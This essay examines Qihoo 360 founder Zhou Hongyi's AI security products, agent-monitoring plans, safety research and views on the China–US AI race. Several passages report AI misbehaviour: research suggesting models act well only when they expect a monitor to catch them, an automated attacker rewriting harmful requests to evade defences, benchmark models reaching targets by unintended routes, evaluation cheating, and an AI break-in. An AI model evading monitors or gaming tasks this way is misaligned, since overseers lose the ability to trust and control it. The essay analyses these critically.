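Tulongfeng (图龙锋) searches software for vulnerabilities. Zhou launched it on 24 June 2026 as China's version of Mythos. According to CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026), its agents divide the work of mapping how an attacker might approach a program, choosing the riskiest parts and following data from file to file in search of a flaw. The system then builds an isolated copy of the environment, where it writes and runs attack code to check that the flaw can be exploited, because automated tools often report flaws that nobody could exploit. After each job, the agents review their work and use the lessons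 in the next one.

Zhou chose this design partly because Chinese models were weaker. He put the gap in basic ability at 20% to 30%. *让Agent挖漏洞* (Li Xinma, 2026) reports Zhou's claim that a model worth 80 points can perform at 90 when software manages its tools, knowledge and teamwork. That is a reasonable bet, but Zhou also says that Tulongfeng already equals Mythos, and he has offered no head-to-head test to support that claim.

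Yitianzhen (仪天阵) defends a network that attackers may already have entered. Its agents watch for threats around the clock, check which alerts are real and respond together. Zhou compares the switch to this kind of defence to moving from manual driving to self-driving. The company's announcements in June and September gave no figures for how many attacks Yitianzhen catches or how often it raises false alarms. Those figures would matter a great deal to a buyer, because a system that can cut off attackers might also block legitimate users by mistake. Wang reported in June, in *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos*, that the company was still planning to release Yitianzhen.

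In September 2026, Qihoo 360 described two lines of defence for supervising AI. The first is meant to keep the model secure and its output reliable. The second covers agents for as long as they operate, and lets a company audit what an agent does, intervene and block it. In the October interview, Zhou described this as giving a company's thousands of agents a set of guards that can observe and stop them and shut down their isolated environments at any time.

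Limits on access are the most convincing part of this, because they work whatever the agent's goal is. Guards that are themselves AI agents are less convincing because they also need goals, so by Zhou's own reasoning they could fail in the same way. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor as a kind of grader, and their results suggest that a model that seeks approval may behave well while it expects a monitor to catch dishonesty, then misbehave where it expects the monitor to miss it. The company has published no test of its guards against an agent that is trying to get past them.

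### Outside evidence on Tulongfeng

Many more figures are available for Tulongfeng, though most come from the company. Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026), a launch-day article that the site labels as company publicity, reports a total of 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which regulators had confirmed 105. By 2 September, Qihoo 360 was claiming more than 10,000, with 212 verified by authorities it didn't name. Zhou repeated the 10,000 figure in October. On 4 November, Xu (2026) put the total at over 15,000 in *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理，360图龙锋入选世界互联网大会实践案例*, but gave no new figure for confirmations.

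The confirmed share was therefore about 3% in June and 2% in September. The unconfirmed findings may still be real, since confirmation takes time and the company may not have submitted all of them to a regulator. But the total doesn't measure how serious the flaws are. Accounts differ even on the severity of the confirmed ones. CBINEWS reported that regulators had rated all 105 as high-risk, while the launch-day article reported that rating for only several.

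Zhou says that Microsoft recognised three old flaws: one in the core of Windows that had gone unnoticed for five years, one in Office that had gone unnoticed for eight, and one in Excel that had gone unnoticed for ten. This would be impressive and should be easy to check, but CBINEWS gives no reference numbers for Microsoft's security notices. Li Xinma says that OpenClaw's founder also acknowledged flaws that Tulongfeng had found, four in OpenClaw's core components and 23 in related software. The company's best evidence would be a public list that matches each finding to the vendor's notice.

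Benchmarks offer some support. Xu reports that Tulongfeng was the first system in China to pass an evaluation of vulnerability-finding agents by CAICT, the institute that tested 360 Zhinao in June 2023. It also came first on CyberGym, an international benchmark, by reproducing 99.4% of the vulnerabilities. CyberGym measures how well a system can trigger known flaws, which is easier than finding new ones.

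ExploitGym is harder, because a model must use a known flaw to carry out an attack within a time limit. ITBear's *360安全大模型跻身国际AI安全评测全球第一梯队*, a promotional article from 16 November 2026, reports results for the company's security model on 398 tasks. The model obtained the target file in 230 tasks (58%), and the evaluators confirmed that it had used the specified flaw in 160 (40%). In some of the other 70 tasks where it obtained the file, it may have found another way in. That would be a useful skill for a hacker and a small example of the behaviour that worries Zhou.

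The company built this security model by further training an open-source model, which ITBear doesn't name. It is therefore unclear whether 360 Zhinao, which the 2023 version was built on, deserves any credit for the result.

### The seller's interest

Qihoo 360 sells protection against the danger Zhou describes. Security was a small part of its revenue in 2023, and widespread fear of AI attacks would help that part grow. Its traditional security business is also under threat. In June 2026, TMTPost quoted Zhou as saying that the makers of large models would mercilessly wipe out traditional security companies. If customers believe that traditional defences no longer work, a company with an AI replacement has a chance to survive. Zhou suspects American AI companies of exaggerating their safety problems for publicity, and the same suspicion applies to him.

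The best reply is that the basic danger doesn't depend on Zhou's word. Apollo Research, an outside safety group, worked with OpenAI on the o3 experiment, and METR found cheating in its own evaluation. Zhou also concedes points that someone only trying to sell products might leave out, such as that Chinese models are weak and that today's agents are unlikely to cause very serious damage.

The company acted in line with Zhou's warning when it rejected OpenClaw's design for Nano Work, but this doesn't show how much he would give up for safety alone, because cost favoured the same decision. Wang reports that Zhou gave a second reason for it: an open-ended agent could use tens of millions of tokens on a single task and still produce an unstable result.

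The reply is convincing on whether the danger exists. It is much less convincing on how large the danger is or how good the products are, because most of the evidence on those points comes from Zhou and his company.

### Research behind the safety brand

The company's 2024 technical report contained no safety evaluation, but researchers linked to it have since published work on safety training. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, come from Peking University, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and Qiyuan Tech, and one of the two contact addresses belongs to Qihoo 360. Their method is a close research counterpart to using models to govern models. Three copies of the same model take different roles and improve in turn:

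1. An attacker rewrites harmful requests to get past a model's defences. It earns rewards for succeeding against several models and for keeping the original meaning, and loses them for repeating itself.
2. A defender answers the attacker's requests. It scores −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for an answer that is both safe and helpful.
3. An evaluator learns to sort answers into those three groups, using labels on which several other models have voted.

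The scoring addresses a common problem with safety training. If a refusal earned full marks, the defender could score perfectly by refusing everything.

The team used Alibaba's Qwen3 models in three sizes. After ten rounds, the share of attacks that succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on one public benchmark and from 13.9% to 4.4% on another. Its scores on reasoning, coding and mathematics hardly changed. Over 16 rounds, the attacker's success rate against an ordinary Qwen3-8B rose from about 22% to 68%.

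One of the team's checks shows why the attacker needs variety. Without the penalty for repetition and the other two roles, the attacker kept reusing a few templates and succeeded 98.2% of the time against one weak model but only 0.2% of the time against another. The full method succeeded 85.4% and 6.6% of the time against the same two models.

The evaluator is the weak point, because its judgments determine the rewards for the other two. The largest version reached 98.2% accuracy on the team's own test set, but the 8-billion-parameter version reached only 64.3% and the smallest 56.2%. The team warns that errors could grow as the loop repeats, and says such systems should support human oversight rather than replace it.

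These are good results for a chatbot that must refuse harmful requests, but the team didn't test 360 Zhinao, and the results don't cover agents. An AI defender that refuses to write something dangerous might still open a folder of answers during a task, because nobody has asked it for anything harmful.

Other work from the company deals more with security than with how models behave. ITBear lists conference papers on detecting threats to individual computers and analysing advanced attacks. Qihoo 360's *智能体安全实践报告* is closer to Zhou's concerns. It lists vulnerabilities in agent software and covers attacks through local requests and cloud interfaces. Fixing such flaws would make it harder for an outsider to hijack an agent, but would do little to stop an agent from misbehaving in pursuit of the goal its owner gave it.

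## Zhou on China's race with the United States

Zhou argues that AI threatens its users, and also threatens China as long as the United States has better AI. The urgency of the second threat depends partly on how far behind China is, and Zhou has changed his estimate of that gap several times.

### How far behind

Early in 2023 Zhou said that ChatGPT was two years ahead of Chinese models. He withdrew that estimate in June, when he opened 360 Zhinao to its first testers. Li reports in *360 releases Smart Brain* that Zhou now believed Chinese models had caught up in many respects with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and were gaining on GPT-4 far faster than he had expected. Zhou was promoting a new product that day, and models that had caught up "in many respects" could still be far behind in others.

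Zhou was pessimistic again in February 2024, after OpenAI showed Sora, a model that generates video from a written description. He wrote on the social network Weibo that Chinese models looked close to GPT-3.5 on the surface but were a year and a half behind GPT-4, and that the gap with the United States might be growing. He also thought that a model able to learn from the world's video would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. He expected this in perhaps a year or two rather than ten or twenty.

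In fact, the gap shrank. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 compared the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The American lead fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. Two years also looks too long in hindsight, because the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

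The period covered by the AGI forecast ended in February 2026, and Zhou doesn't seem to think the forecast came true. In the October 2026 interview with TMTPost, he accused American companies of declaring the age of AGI by lowering the standard from AI as brilliant as Einstein to AI agents that outperform an ordinary person.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Zhou publicly offered DeepSeek his company's help against cyberattacks, and Qihoo 360 soon added R1 to its own search app, Nano AI Search.

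By June 2026, Zhou was giving the gap as a percentage. CBINEWS reports him saying that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in underlying capability, and that China could not wait for them to catch up before it acted. ChinaTechNews' English-language article *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"* (2026) shortens this to a capability gap with American models, in a passage about Tulongfeng. Readers could easily take that as an admission that Tulongfeng trails Mythos, but Zhou was claiming that the two were equal. The figure can't be checked because he named no test, and a score 25% lower could mean a delay of a few months or several years.

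A month later Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who had visited the Chinese developer Moonshot, put the gap at three to five months, down from six to nine, according to a July 2026 report on the business site Huxiu. This is one expert's judgement, but it can be tested against later releases. By October Zhou was saying that Chinese models had reached the threshold of the world's first tier. He gave part of the credit to distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. To the extent that those other models are American, a short lag is weak evidence of whether China could take the lead.

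### The case for a Chinese Mythos

Zhou set out this case in the speech that launched Tulongfeng. According to Sina's transcript, *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026), he said that for thirty years serious flaws were so hard to find that a good one could sell for a million dollars or more. This scarcity, he said, kept attack and defence roughly in balance. Mythos then took less than a day to find a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Zhou cited estimates that such a find might cost under $1,000 in computing.

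Zhou called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" because a country that can keep finding flaws can repair its own systems and secretly collect ways into everyone else's. He also pointed out that the US government had ordered Anthropic to close Mythos 5 and a milder public version, Fable 5, to foreigners. The government cited national security after users got around Fable's safeguards. Zhou said Washington wanted a monopoly on a strategic asset. The order is consistent with that explanation, but also with a simpler fear that criminals would get the tool.

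Zhou calls China's position a "second one-way transparency". In the first, foreign hacking groups operated undetected inside Chinese networks, and he says Qihoo 360 spent 20 years learning to detect them. In the second, Chinese systems would look "like a sieve" to attackers because their AI finds vulnerabilities faster than Chinese experts can.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Zhou a concrete example of this disadvantage. According to *Mutually assured disruption* (Shen, 2026), the project let more than 40 organisations use Mythos in April to strengthen their defences, but excluded China. Zhou complained that American organisations could scan Chinese systems with a tool that China couldn't even look at.

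Zhou answered with his own alliance, 磐石之盾 ("Shield of Rock"), which gives selected companies early access to Tulongfeng and to the defence system Yitianzhen. Caijing lists ten first members, including the chip designers Phytium, Hygon and Biren, the operating-system makers Kylin and UnionTech, and the database company Dameng. These companies make domestic replacements for foreign technology and can repair their own products. But Zhou says some of the most impressive flaws Tulongfeng found were in Windows and Office. Only Microsoft can repair those, and Zhou names it as a member of Glasswing.

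China's exclusion from Glasswing is also less complete than Zhou suggests. When Glasswing's members fix a flaw in widely used software, Chinese users can install the patch too. They have to install it quickly, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and Zhou warns that AI could turn a patch released in the morning into a working attack by evening.

Zhou's claim that China already has an equal to Mythos remains hard to judge. The day after the launch, Ofonagoro's *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described verification as unclear. Tulongfeng's first place on CyberGym doesn't settle it, because the company announcement in Caijing, *刷新世界纪录！360图龙锋以99.4%漏洞挖掘成功率登顶CyberGym* (2026), mentions rival entries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but gives no score for Mythos.

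### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

According to Shen, Zhou argues that a domestic Mythos would give China a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", like that of nuclear-armed states. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows that the other could still strike back after an attack, and neither can remove that threat by studying the other's weapons.

A software flaw is a much worse deterrent. A country that reveals the flaw it holds also shows its rival what to repair, so it has to threaten in vague terms. The rival may also find the flaw on its own. Better tools for finding flaws can therefore make a defender much safer without any threats. Suppose a system has 100 unknown flaws and an attacker finds 60 of them. If the defender's tool finds and repairs 10% of all flaws, independently of the attacker's search, the attacker is left with 54. If the tool finds and repairs 60%,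 the attacker is left with 24, or fewer if similar tools tend to find the same flaws.

Both countries also run much of the same software. Each time Qihoo 360 has reported a Windows flaw to Microsoft, it has protected Chinese users but given up a possible way into American computers, which by Zhou's own analogy is a small step toward disarmament. Keeping a flaw secret would leave Chinese users exposed along with American ones.

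Zhou made a better version of the argument in the speech, where he said that the danger lies less in any particular flaw than in who can keep finding them. A country with that ability could replace the flaws its rival repairs, and knowing this would deter the rival to some extent. But the deterrence would depend on finding new flaws faster than the rival fixes them, and on the attacked country knowing whom to retaliate against. The defensive half of Zhou's case doesn't depend on deterrence, since China has good reason to find and repair its own flaws first in any case.

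### Open models and borrowed chips

In the October interview, Zhou's plan for winning the wider race rested on open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. He called open source certain to win and expected "sovereign models" to spread in five stages:

1. Countries in China's Belt and Road programme use them.
2. American institutions run them on their own computers.
3. Companies train them further on private data.
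4. Households use them in the living room.
5. Robots and self-driving cars carry them.

Zhou predicted that more than half of all tokens will eventually go through models inside companies and homes. Ten days later he told The Paper, a Shanghai news site, that by "sovereign" he meant that users control the model, the computing power and the data, and own the knowledge that their agents build up (*周鸿祎谈DeepSeek开源*, 2026). A company that rents its AI has to accept price rises and may have to stop work if the supplier changes the service. Zhou also had a related product to offer, a "sovereign AI operating system" that some government bodies and companies already used.

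There is decent evidence that open Chinese models are spreading. Huxiu reports that in mid-July 2026 they handled 36 trillion tokens in a week on OpenRouter, a service through which developers choose among many models, and had led American models there for twelve weeks running. OpenRouter's figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they are a poor measure of the whole market. Nearly 200 American companies and organisations also wrote to the White House to oppose a ban on Chinese open models. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July, safety restrictions stopped the leading closed American models from helping to analyse the break-in, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open model from Zhipu.

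This popularity gives China influence but little control. Zhou recommends that customers run models on their own servers, and if an American bank does this with a Chinese model, nobody in China can raise the price or switch it off. Openness also suits Qihoo 360, which no longer competes on base models and built its current security model on another developer's open model.

Zhou doesn't apply the principle to everything, though. He says Americans fear open source because a petty criminal could get hold of an AI hacker, and that they treat it like nuclear proliferation. Yet he gave Tulongfeng, the most dangerous tool he sells, first to selected companies and operators of critical infrastructure, a choice much like Anthropic's.

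Zhou acknowledges that chips are the weakest part of the plan. He thinks the gap in algorithms is narrowing while a lack of computing power holds China back. He advises training on American chips for now and using Chinese chips for inference, the work of answering users once a model has been trained. The split makes technical sense because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly for weeks, while a company can spread users' requests over many smaller groups of chips.

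DeepSeek's results on Huawei's Ascend chips support the inference half. In Ifeng's *周鸿祎谈DeepSeek与华为联手* (2026), from 3 December, Zhou discusses figures from live traffic. On some measures, a single Ascend chip had 30% to 40% of the performance of the Nvidia system used for comparison, but the median wait for the first word of an answer differed by only 72 milliseconds. At off-peak prices, each chip could bring DeepSeek about 118 yuan an hour in revenue, which Zhou distinguished from profit.

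The rise of more than 35 times in effective output per chip is weak evidence of how good Huawei's chips are. DeepSeek stores the results of processing text that turns up repeatedly, and could reuse them 97.2% of the time. The chips therefore had to process only 2.8% of the text afresh, and 1 ÷ 0.028 is about 36. Storing results would also help on Nvidia's chips. A short wait also doesn't mean that an Ascend chip can serve as many people as an Nvidia chip. At 30% to 40% of the speed, the same work needs roughly two and a half to three times as many chips. That is expensive, but it supports Zhou's point that China can run a good service without matching Nvidia.

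Zhou's own company may find his advice on training hard to follow. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding Qihoo 360 to the Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending listed organisations most American technology without a licence. The department named two dozen Chinese organisations and cited the risk that they would help to obtain goods for military use. Qihoo 360 therefore needs a licence even for chips that other Chinese companies can buy freely. This may have been one reason the company left base models to others, though its losses in 2022 and 2023 would have been a sufficient reason on their own.

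### What Zhou makes of American warnings

Zhou describes the American laboratories as pressing the accelerator while shouting for the brakes. He says the success of Chinese open models put the laboratories under pressure, so they talked up AI that improves itself and then announced AGI. To prove they had it, he says, they competed to report that their models had escaped or hacked somebody. He thinks they call for regulation partly to set conditions so strict that latecomers can't catch up, as a nuclear club might promote non-proliferation. He thinks they also want Washington to tighten sanctions and slow China's open models.

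He also rejects the opposite view, held by some in China, that the warnings are a trap like the American "Star Wars" missile defence programme and that China should ignore them. He thinks the danger is real and that even the exaggerated stories could come true in two or three years if self-improvement works well.

The commercial motive is plausible. Huxiu reports that OpenAI and Anthropic consider open models hard to make safe, and also that open models limit what closed companies can charge. Neither company signed a July letter in which 25 American technology companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, supported open models.

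The timing fits his account less well. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Zhou was then saying that Chinese models were two years behind, so fear of Chinese competition is a poor explanation for the letter. Talk of danger also didn't always benefit the laboratories. By Zhou's own account, Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. OpenAI's admission involved a break-in at another company, which OpenAI is unlikely to have invented for publicity. Zhou is probably right that the laboratories would welcome rules that hurt their rivals, but that gives him little reason to discount the incidents.

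### Danger as a reason to race

Zhou reportedly said in 2023 that not developing AI is the greatest insecurity. The exact wording is less certain than the idea, which recurs in his June 2026 speech. In that speech, he treats the danger of Mythos as a reason for China to build its own equivalent.

Others with similar fears have drawn the opposite conclusion. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement in Beijing proposing red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. If Mythos is as capable as Zhou says, it is at or near that line, and a Chinese equivalent would be too.

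Zhou's position has a practical advantage, because China can repair its own software without anyone's agreement, while a pause works only if rivals join it. But his advice looks worse if both countries follow it, because each would then have a reason to build stronger attack tools and hurry towards the self-improving AI he fears. His comparison with nuclear weapons also leaves out the treaties that nuclear states have signed to limit their arsenals.
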